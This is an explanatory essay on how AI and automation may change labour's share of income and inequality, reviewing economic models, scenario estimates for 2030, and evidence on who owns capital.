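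New tasks for people counteract displacement. If the economy with ten tasks dropped one of its five automated tasks and added custom design, which only people could do, labour's share would return to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. In their model, labour's share can stay stable over long periods of automation because new tasks offset the displacement. However, a new task helps workers only if they do it better than machines. Nothing in the model guarantees a supply of such tasks, and more capable AI could do many new tasks from the start.

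Automation that displaces workers in one industry can also shift activity to others. American agriculture mechanised quickly between 1850 and 1870, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But activity shifted to manufacturing and other industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Overall demand for labour rose.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that further automation would raise average wages in rich countries. They estimate that in each of the 12 countries they studied, a fall in the labour share would increase output by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. They attribute 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Their theory is consistent with the example of the 100 machines, but the estimates are fragile. They depend on the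 logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in cents instead of dollars or euros would change them. In a task-based model, the effect of automation on wages depends on how much a machine costs compared with the worker it replaces, which can't be inferred from the total value of capital per hour. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and say that a fall in the labour share caused by market power would be expected to lower wages.

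### Bottlenecks

In Zeira's model, each task keeps its fraction of income even if machines make it almost free. If that were true, the capital share should have climbed steadily over two centuries of automation. Aghion and colleagues change this assumption by making the elasticity between tasks less than 1. Tasks are then complements, and having a great deal of one does not make up for having little of another. With a share $\beta$ of tasks automated, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share becomes

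$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between tasks. The first part grows as machines take over more tasks. The second shrinks as capital accumulates, because machine-made goods become cheap and people don't buy enough extra to keep spending on them constant. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth, such as many services, take up a growing part of the economy.

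The capital share can rise or fall as machines take over more tasks, depending on how much capital per worker grows over the same period. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the capital share starts at 40%, and machines go from doing half of all tasks to doing 80%. If capital per worker grows fourfold, the capital share rises to 73%. If it grows 16-fold, the share stays at 40%, and if it grows 32-fold, the share falls to 25%.

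Aghion and colleagues give a more extreme example in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, but labour still earns about two-thirds of income in the long run because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. The outcome depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast capital accumulates. Aghion and colleagues don't present the example as a forecast, and they write that economists don't know enough about automation to choose between the possible assumptions.

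Computers provide some evidence for the bottleneck argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over those years, but its price fell even faster. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, lower than most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. They argue that those estimates also include firms automating more tasks in response to high wages, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are.

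Jones and Tonetti also work out the effect of machines doing all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put this work at half of labour's income and a third of GDP. At their elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the economy would limit the gain. At 0.75, it would more than triple. The automated work would become free, so all income would go to the people doing the remaining work and the owners of the capital used in it. At 0.3, their incomes would rise by almost 80%. Labour's share of total income would fall from two-thirds to a half, with the other half going to capital owners.

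The calculation assumes that the displaced cognitive workers remain idle. In practice, many would look for work in the remaining occupations, which would increase output but hold down wages there. A bottleneck can keep labour's share high without protecting the workers whose tasks machines have taken over. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay, because the worker becomes the scarce part of a more productive process. Jones's example is radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training them. When machines can do all of a job's tasks, as self-driving cars can for Uber drivers, its pay falls.

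The result also depends on whether some human tasks remain essential. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the capital share eventually goes to zero if machines can never do 3% of tasks, and to 100% if they can eventually do every task. The two economies look almost the same for decades, so a stable labour share over the next 20 years would be poor evidence of which outcome to expect.

The bottleneck could also be something other than human labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), economist Timothy Taylor's account of Jones's argument, points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. If these limited production, the income would go to their owners and count towards the capital share. The bottleneck argument therefore favours workers only while their labour is the scarce input.

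### Three cases for AI

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine these ideas in a model with three inputs. Physical capital, $K$, includes computer chips and robots as well as ordinary machinery and buildings. Human cognitive work, $H$, and AI software, $AI$, together provide the instructions that tell physical capital what to do. The total supply of instructions is $S$:

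$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha)S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The exponents $\theta$ and $\omega$ determine the elasticities of substitution, each of which is below 1 when its exponent is negative and above 1 when its exponent is between 0 and 1. Growiec and colleagues always make $\theta$ negative, so robots and instructions are of little use without each other. They vary $\omega$, which describes how easily AI replaces human thought, and assume that AI grows faster than human cognitive work. If governments do nothing, the long-run shares of income are as follows.

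| Case | Labour | Physical capital | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool that people use | Constant, above zero | Constant, above zero | 0 |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Constant, above zero | Constant, above zero | 0 |
| AI does all essential tasks | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the first case, $\omega$ is negative and human thought is the bottleneck. AI becomes plentiful while people remain scarce, so the income from instructions goes to people. In the second case, partial automation, AI takes over some tasks completely and workers move to the others. Output rises by much more than in the first case, and software owners may do well for longer, but human work eventually becomes the scarce input again. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate how long this takes, so the table gives little information about what workers would earn in the meantime.

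In the third case, full automation, AI can replace people in every task, $\omega$ is above zero, and the human contribution to $S$ becomes negligible as AI grows. Labour's share of income goes to zero, though this does not by itself determine the level of wages. The split between the owners of physical capital and the owners of software remains open.

Once human work no longer matters, owners of the AI software that replaced it receive a shrinking share of income if software grows faster than hardware, and that share eventually approaches zero. This is because the ratio of software income to physical capital income is proportional to $(AI/K)^{\theta}$, and $\theta$ is negative. At an elasticity of 0.5, if software and hardware start with equal shares and software grows 100-fold relative to hardware, software's share drops from 50% to about 1%. AI software is easy to copy, but every copy needs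 a chip to run on, and physical work also needs a robot. Chips and robots therefore become the bottleneck, and their owners receive the income. A tax on the use of AI models would then have a shrinking base.

This also requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. One of Growiec and colleagues' general assumptions is that physical capital and the supply of instructions grow at the same rate in the long run, which fits the third case badly. With equal growth rates, software's share of income would stay constant. If $\theta$ were positive and software grew faster, software's share would rise and physical capital's share would shrink instead.

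Market power could also change the division. Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, though they do not require perfect competition. A company with a much better model than its rivals could charge chip owners for most of the difference in value, even if running another copy cost it nothing. Growiec and colleagues expect a few large companies to dominate AI services, and they allow that software's share may rise steeply before it falls. A software share near zero is more plausible if good models are widely available.

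It is also uncertain which kind of physical capital would be scarce. Computers' share of income has so far fallen as they became abundant, whereas a bottleneck's share would rise. If chips keep getting cheaper quickly, the scarce input may be robots, electricity or land. Labour's share would still fall to zero under full automation, but the income would go to different owners.

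## How far could labour's share fall?

Labour's share of American income could fall from 60% to 45% by 2030 if AI improves and spreads extremely fast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for the most dramatic of its three scenarios, to which it attaches no probabilities. In the mildest scenario, the share barely moves. Models of the very long run give a wider range, from a stable labour share to zero.

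The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful and how disruptive people expect AI to be, and records of Claude use supply the paper's estimate of how much work AI already affects. But Korinek and colleagues publish their equations and inputs, and readers can enter their own assumptions in a public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

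### Three scenarios for 2030

The task-based model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of workers, and AI can do or assist with their tasks. AI affects everyone else, from builders to cleaners, only indirectly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes the tasks complements. Korinek and colleagues take this value from earlier research, where estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

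The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of today's human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

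Multiplying the first two rows shows that AI does or assists with 4%, 12% or 30% of today's human work. The paper's inputs for mid-2026 imply 1.4%. The model's results follow, with GDP and wages compared with an economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
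| Wages in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, demand for building, repair and care rises as the economy grows richer, but laid-off office workers are slow to move into those jobs. Wages in those jobs rise by a third, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's total income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, so owners of capital receive almost the whole gain.

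Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and entered their answers into the model. The median result was a labour share of 57%, close to the figure in the substantial scenario.

### Where the 15 points go

Leaving aside unemployment, which barely changes the result, the labour share in the model is

$$s_L = 1 - \left[0.4 + 0.6\,\psi m d\left(e^{-(1-\sigma)a} - n\right)\right]\left(\frac{r}{\bar r}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

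Here $m$ is the fraction of human work that AI can affect, $d$ is how often people use AI, $\psi$ is the fraction of that use that replaces workers, and $n$ is the number of new human tasks per automated task. The term $a$ is the logarithm of the productivity gain, $\sigma$ is the elasticity between tasks, and $r/\bar r$ is the cost of renting capital relative to its level without AI.

In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27% of human work (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). If spending on each task stayed the same, this would move 16 points of income to capital and leave labour with 44%. But the automated tasks become much cheaper, and customers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. This reduces the shift to 11 points, which would leave labour with 49%. A further four points go to capital because the boom makes capital scarce and raises its return.

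The same formula gives a rough limit for automation that stops at cognitive work. If machines did all cognitive work, with the extreme scenario's productivity gain and a normal return on capital, labour's share of income would be 35%. If AI made that work ten times cheaper, the share would be 48%, because physical work would become a tighter bottleneck. If AI barely reduced the cost, the share would be 23%. Labour's share could approach zero in this model only if machines took over physical work as well.

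### Why the supply of capital matters

In a competitive economy, the savings from automation go either to workers or to capital owners. In this model, as a first approximation,

$$0.6\,\Delta \ln w + 0.4\,\Delta \ln r \approx 0.6\,m d a$$

where $w$ is the average wage. The right-hand side is the total saving. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, $r$ doesn't change and the whole saving goes to wages. Economists often assume this for the long run, because people can always build more machines. Owners still receive more income in total, but only because they have invested more. If capital expands slowly, its return rises, and every 1% increase in the cost of renting capital takes about two-thirds of a percent off wages.

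Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% increase in its rental cost, a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose a high value because investors around the world finance computing equipment, and firms can build it in a year or two. They have no direct measurement of this response, so they reran the extreme scenario with other values.

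| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental cost | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

The labour share varies by only eight percentage points, while the average wage ranges from 9% below its no-AI level to 30% above it. So even an accurate forecast of labour's share would be a poor guide to the average wage.

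Outcomes for cognitive workers also depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, cognitive wages end up 42% lower than without AI, but unemployment in the group is only 2.6%. If they adjust very slowly, cognitive wages are 3% higher than without AI and unemployment in the group is 24%.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model leaves out advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out households' saving decisions. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so investors might demand a higher return than the model allows. Korinek and colleagues say this could raise the return on capital substantially, which would move the results towards the left of the table above.

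The model also leaves out weak demand. In a real downturn, laid-off workers spend less, which leads other firms to lay off more people. The model assumes, too, that an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Both simplifications probably make the extreme scenario look milder than it would be.

The scenarios leave out the possibility that machines get better at tasks they already do, which would raise labour's share if tasks are complements. Anthropic reports that the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

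### Can capital keep up with automation?

Capital has more time to expand over several decades, but workers may wait a long time to benefit. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna assume that robots replace workers easily, that ordinary machines and buildings do not, and that low-skilled workers save nothing. In their model, wages fall at first because robots compete with people. Wages recover as owners invest in ordinary capital, which makes workers more productive, but the recovery can take generations. Inequality increases even though the economy grows faster.

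Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, return to the case that Aghion and colleagues described, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Bond and Kremens also let people choose how much to save and work. Labour then keeps a stable share of income if

$$\theta < (1-\sigma)(A-\delta-\rho)$$

where $\theta$ is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year and $\sigma$ is again the elasticity between tasks. $A$ is output per unit of capital in a fully automated economy, $\delta$ is the annual cost of holding capital, including depreciation, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. The second bracket determines how fast owners would accumulate capital. If automation is faster than this limit, all income eventually goes to capital, an outcome that Bond and Kremens call capital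 dominance.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5, $A$ is 17% a year, $\delta$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 2%. Labour's long-run share then goes to zero if more than 5% of the remaining tasks are automated each year. It is 27% at a rate of 1% a year and 6% at 4%, so labour can lose most of its share at rates well below that 5% limit.

The result also depends on people choosing to work less as they get richer, which keeps labour scarce. If they kept working the same hours, capital dominance would begin at a slower rate of automation. Workers' consumption keeps growing even under capital dominance, but falls further and further behind capital owners' consumption.

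In a first calibration, Bond and Kremens estimated that current American automation is below the limit. They used Daron Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect over ten years, which are close to the modest scenario for 2030, so their result offers little reassurance if AI advances faster than that.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead examine whether human work ever runs out. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. If human work can be endlessly complex, and enough of it is very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. Wages collapse if that complexity has a limit, because machines eventually reach it. They can also start falling before then if automation outpaces the growth of capital.

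### Can labour's share reach zero without wages falling?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also concludes that labour's share goes to zero, but finds that total wages don't fall below their level before AGI. The paper's two main assumptions are that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

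Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy expands. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, and hospitality may be supplementary. Firms eventually automate all bottlenecks, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an economy with ever more computing power. People can keep some supplementary work, but their pay cannot rise above the cost of having computers do the same work.

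If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and $A$ is now the output from each unit of computing power. Workers receive $AH$, so their share is $H/(Q+H)$. When computers provide nine times as much as people, labour's share is 10%. When they provide 99 times as much, it is 1%. Total wages stay at $AH$ throughout.

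Labour's share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform $10^{21}$ operations per second, and estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for a human brain. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as the lower estimate for a brain, replacing eight billion people would take 80,000 times the world's 2023 capacity. Computing power would then have to grow about 720,000-fold from its 2023 level to bring labour's share down to 10%. The fall could happen much sooner if AI needs far less computing power than a brain to do most jobs, as it may, but we can't get a date from the theory.

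Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so if they earn more outside it, total wages must have gone up. But the argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to increase the supply of such inputs.

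Ordinary machines create a similar problem while they are scarce, because automation would have raised their price and the zone would have to pay it. This helps explain why average wages can fall in the scenarios for 2030 but not in Restrepo's model. Restrepo's result also applies only to workers as a group. People with a particular skill take a pay cut when AI suddenly becomes able to do the last task that needed it.

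Other critics doubt that AI will be able to do all bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds one essential physical task that machines can never do. If physical work always receives a fixed fraction of income, labour's share settles at that fraction instead of zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking AI's output, which can look valuable while damaging the economy if left unchecked. Restrepo would expect AI to learn to do both physical work and checking.

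### Will people keep paying for human work?

The main objection to the idea that labour's share could fall to zero is that people may want some things because a person made or did them. A diner might prefer a human waiter, or a concertgoer a human pianist, even if a machine performed just as well. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell have discussed this possibility. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for whatever a machine lacks, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child much better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". This reply is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so when the person is part of what the customer is buying.

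For labour to keep its share, spending on human work has to grow as fast as total income. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on human services, the supply of those services stays fixed, and machine-made output grows 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between human services and machine-made goods is 1, human services keep their 10% share. If it is 0.5, their share rises to 92%, because people accept much higher prices to keep buying them. If it is 2, their share falls to 1%. In that last case, an hour of human work still buys ten times as many machine-made goods as before, so the people doing it could be well paid even though labour's share is very small.

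Labour's share could also stay above zero if people spend a larger part of their income on human services as they get richer. *Growth Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021) examines an economy in which machines can eventually do the work in any industry. Workers can keep moving to industries where people still have an advantage, but labour's share goes to zero if spending patterns stop changing as incomes grow. Human services would prevent this only if customers refused services provided by machines at any price.

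Households already spend a lot on restaurants, teaching and care, but this is weak evidence of what they will want in future, because they have rarely been able to buy an equally good service from a machine for less.

Even a strong preference for human work might not keep labour's share near 60%. Suppose machines make everything except human services, the economy invests 30% of its income in machine-made equipment, and 80% of the price of human services goes to the people who provide them. If households bought only human services, labour would receive 56% of income (0.7 × 0.8). For labour to receive 30%, households would have to spend 54% of their budgets on human services.

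## Why does it matter who owns the capital?

A falling labour share makes household incomes more unequal only if the richest households receive a larger fraction of capital income than of wages. Suppose the richest tenth of households own 70% of an economy's capital and earn 35% of its wages. With a capital share of 40%, they receive 28% of national income from capital (0.4 × 0.7) and 21% from work (0.6 × 0.35), or 49% altogether. The table shows how that total changes as the capital share rises, and how it would differ if the same households owned less capital.

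| Capital share | Top tenth owns 70% of capital | Top tenth owns 35% | Top tenth owns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 35% | 25% |
| 55% | 54% | 35% | 21% |
| 100% | 70% | 35% | 10% |

If the top tenth owns 70% of capital and earns 35% of wages, each extra point of capital share adds 0.35 points to its share of income. If it owns only 35% of capital, the division between labour and capital makes no difference to its share. If everyone owns the same amount, a rising capital share makes incomes more equal, because equal payments from capital replace unequal wages.

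For a rising capital share to increase income inequality, ownership of capital must be unequal and the big owners must also have high incomes overall. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, illustrates this with unemployment benefits. Their Gini coefficient is usually above 0.9 because most people receive none in a given year, yet paying out more in benefits reduces inequality because the recipients are mostly poor. Capital income would have a similar effect if it went mainly to people who were otherwise poor.

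Some capital income goes to people with little or no pay. ABC News reports in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group* (2026) that families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group in the United States, and most people of that age have retired. But according to *Homoploutia* (2021), a growing percentage of Americans with high capital incomes also have high labour incomes.

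### Who owns American capital

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* estimate what each wealth group owns, using a survey of families to divide up the national totals. In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of households held an estimated 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% held about $28 trillion of them and the next 9% held about $21 trillion. The richest 0.1% held about $13 trillion, nearly half of the top 1%'s total. These figures include shares in both private and listed corporations, but leave out partnerships and sole proprietors' businesses.

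Wealth is more concentrated than income, and shares are more concentrated than wealth. Trammell and Patel give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares at all in 2022. Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Most other shareholders own theirs through funds and retirement accounts.

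Pensions are spread much more widely. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% hold 6.6% of the entitlements in defined-benefit pensions, which promise a fixed income in retirement. Defined-contribution pensions, which pay out whatever the saver's investments are worth, are more concentrated. It estimates that the richest 1%, excluding the top 0.1%, hold 10.6% of those, compared with 5.0% of defined-benefit entitlements.

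### Why a house or a pension may gain little

Ordinary families mostly own a different kind of capital from the kind that automation makes more productive. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel argue that an inexpensive house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from a leap in automation. It has no role in making chips, robots or energy, and it provides the same shelter however productive machines become. Its owner gains only if other people will pay more to live there. Little of the price is for land as such, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Much of it is for being near other people, which may be worth less if fewer people need to commute.

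However, homeowners have benefited from past growth. Rognlie found that housing accounted for all of the long-run rise in capital's net share in the large rich economies. Rising incomes could push up house prices again wherever it is hard to build. Trammell and Patel's argument is therefore strongest for full automation, when living near a job no longer matters.

A defined-benefit pension has a similar limitation. A retired teacher promised $30,000 a year receives $30,000 even if the pension fund's shares double in value. The employer, or the taxpayer behind it, gains by contributing less. A defined-contribution pension invested in shares does rise with company profits, but mostly those of listed companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Founders, early employees and large investors own most of these firms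 while they are growing fastest. Small savers can still gain indirectly, because listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private AI companies.

Trammell and Patel calculate that if every kind of capital became equally productive, the American income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as the wealth Gini, as the capital share approached 100%. It could go higher if the most concentrated kinds of capital gained most.

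### How the capital share affects the Gini coefficient

Milanovic measures this link by splitting the Gini coefficient of total income into a part from labour and a part from capital:

$$G = s_l R_l G_l + s_c R_c G_c$$

Here $s_l$ and $s_c$ are the labour and capital shares, and $G_l$ and $G_c$ are the Gini coefficients of each kind of income. $R_l$ and $R_c$ measure how closely people's ranking by each kind of income matches their ranking by total income. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same. For unemployment benefits, the value is negative. If nothing else changes, moving one percentage point of income from labour to capital changes the Gini coefficient of total income by $R_c G_c - R_l G_l$ points, where a point is 0.01.

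Milanovic calculated these numbers from 138 household surveys in 17 rich countries, up to 2013. $G_c$ averages about 0.9 and $G_l$ about 0.5. With recent values of 0.51 for $R_c$ and 0.6 for $R_l$, each extra percentage point of capital share adds 0.0016 to the Gini coefficient. A 10-point rise in the capital share would therefore raise a Gini coefficient of 0.40 to about 0.416.

The link varies a lot between countries and has become stronger over time. With Milanovic's averages for the other terms, $R_c$ has to be above one-third for a rising capital share to increase inequality. In Sweden, $R_c$ was about 0.2 in the mid-1970s, so a higher capital share might have slightly reduced inequality there, but $R_c$ had reached 0.5 by 2000. In the United States, it rose from 0.54 in the late 1970s to 0.64 in 2013.

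These figures are probably too low, because rich people often refuse to take part in surveys or understate their capital income. American surveys for 2004 put capital income at 6% of market income, compared with 10% in tax records. $R_c$ was 0.64 in the surveys and 0.78 in the tax records. With the tax figures for capital and Milanovic's averages for labour, each one-point rise in capital's share would add about 0.4 points to the Gini coefficient. At that rate, the 15-point fall in labour's share in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would add six points, compared with 2.4 at the average rate for rich countries. Both results apply a formula suited to small changes to a much larger one, and neither the surveys nor the tax records count the profits that companies retain.

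Studies that test directly for a link between the capital share and inequality have reached different results. Bengtsson and Waldenström's *Capital Shares and Income Inequality* (2018) covers 15 advanced economies, with data for some going back to the mid-nineteenth century. Milanovic reports that they found a fairly strong correlation between the capital share and the income share of the top 1%, which weakened but did not disappear when they controlled for other factors. Bengtsson and Waldenström stress that the link depends on technology, institutions and the make-up of people's incomes, all of which change.

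Maura Francese and Carlos Mulas-Granados found that the capital share had almost no effect on income inequality. They broke down changes in the Gini coefficient of disposable income in 43 countries between the 1970s and 2010, and attributed most of the increase to wages becoming more concentrated. Across 93 countries, they found no significant link between the capital share and inequality after adding controls. Their breakdown relies on surveys that miss much of the capital income at the top, and the Gini coefficient is less sensitive to the top 1% than a measure of that group's income. Even so, a rising capital share seems to have contributed much less than wages to the increase in inequality that surveys recorded over those decades.

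### When automation raises the return on wealth

The calculations so far hold the distribution of ownership fixed. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that doing so misses most of automation's effect on top incomes. They estimate that in 1980 the top 1% of Americans by income received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labour income. With that gap of seven percentage points unchanged, an eight-point rise in the capital share would add only about 0.6 points to the top 1%'s share of income, but that share actually rose from 10% to 20% between 1980 and 2012.

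In their model, automation also makes ownership more concentrated. Households save and build up wealth, but each year a fraction of them lose everything and start again from their wages. This stands for failed businesses, heirs who spend the family fortune, and people who die without leaving anything. New savers must keep replacing the lost capital, and they need a higher return to do so when production uses more capital relative to labour. In the simplest version, the long-run return on wealth is

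$$r = \rho + p\,\eta\,\alpha$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $p$ is the yearly chance of losing everything, $\eta$ measures how reluctant people are to postpone consumption, and $\alpha$ is the net capital share. Moll and colleagues set $p$ at 4.5% and $\eta$ at 2, so a 10-point rise in the net capital share raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. A higher return makes fortunes grow faster between losses, and the longest-lived fortunes pull further away from the rest.

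This simple version produces much less inequality at the top than there is in reality. Moll and colleagues therefore add risky business capital, which only 6.6% of households can buy, while everyone else holds safe bonds. This distinction also fits how returns have changed. The long-run safe interest rate in the United States fell by three percentage points between 1960 and 2020, while the return on business capital rose by one or two points after 1970. Savers with money in the bank missed that increase, while wealthy investors who borrowed to buy businesses gained from both changes.

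Moll and colleagues then raise the capital share from 34.5% to 42.8%, as happened in American corporations between 1980 and 2014, by automating routine jobs. Each automated task becomes 30% cheaper. In the long run:

- Wages at the 25th percentile of the wage distribution fall by 10%, and wages at the 95th percentile rise by 7%.
- Total incomes in the bottom half of the income distribution fall by 5% to 10%, and those between the 50th and 80th percentiles barely change.
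- Incomes rise by about 20% at the bottom of the top 1%, and by 55% for the top 0.1%.

In the model, automation increases inequality at the top by roughly 70% as much as it rose in the data. This implies that the top 0.1%'s share of the top 1%'s income would rise from about 35% to about 45%. In a standard model with an unlimited supply of capital, the same automation raises incomes at every level by between 10% and 18%.

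The calculation assumes that automation caused the whole fall in labour's share, which is doubtful given the evidence for other causes. Higher markups or lower taxes on capital would affect top incomes in the same way, so the match with the data does not show that automation was responsible. The model also reproduces much of the rise in top inequality in the long run, but American top incomes rose faster than it predicts.

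It is also unclear how much of that rise came from capital. Capital income explains about 30% of income growth at the very top between 1980 and 2012 in tax records, and about 70% in data that also include retained profits and other untaxed income. Part of the disagreement is over the owner-managed businesses that Smith, Yagan and colleagues studied, whose profits may really be pay for the owners' work.

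### AI may narrow wage gaps and widen wealth gaps

Past automation mainly replaced routine work, which tends to be low-paid, while AI can do a lot of well-paid office work. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) adapt Moll and colleagues' model to find out how much this difference changes the result. They use British survey data from 2016 to 2020 on the pay, occupations and wealth of 28,588 employees. About 60% of workers at the 90th income percentile are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The best-paid workers also own the most wealth and keep more of it in shares.

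The main version assumes that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as earlier automation did between 1980 and 2014. In a second version, AI replaces workers but also makes some workers more valuable, which mostly helps those with middle and high incomes. In a third, firms decide how much AI to adopt. The table gives the long-run changes.

| Change | Earlier automation | AI replaces workers | AI also helps some workers | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
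|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (percentage points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Wage inequality falls because AI displaces well-paid workers, while low-paid workers gain from higher productivity. The highest earners still gain overall, because their capital income rises by more than their wages fall. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt much more, since replacing a well-paid worker saves more money. The extra adoption nearly doubles the effect on the wealth Gini.

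Well-paid employees with few shares are the most likely to lose from AI. Rockall and colleagues treat property and defined-benefit pensions as safe assets that do not benefit from higher returns on capital. A hospital manager with a good salary, a house and a public-sector pension could therefore lose wages to AI and gain little from those higher returns.

The wealth result is not fully independent of Moll and colleagues' work. The wealth Gini rises by about seven points in each of the table's first three columns, whichever workers the technology displaces, because each column assumes the same rise in the capital share and the same mechanism turns that rise into higher returns. If investors supplied more capital at the usual return, wealth gaps would widen less. The table compares long-run outcomes, and the model adjusts slowly, so the full change in wealth would probably come well after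 2048.

The fall in wage inequality is also uncertain. Workers in the model cannot change occupation or become unemployed, so displaced professionals never push down pay in other jobs. Rockall and colleagues also leave out new kinds of work AI might create.

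## Would inequality keep growing after full automation?

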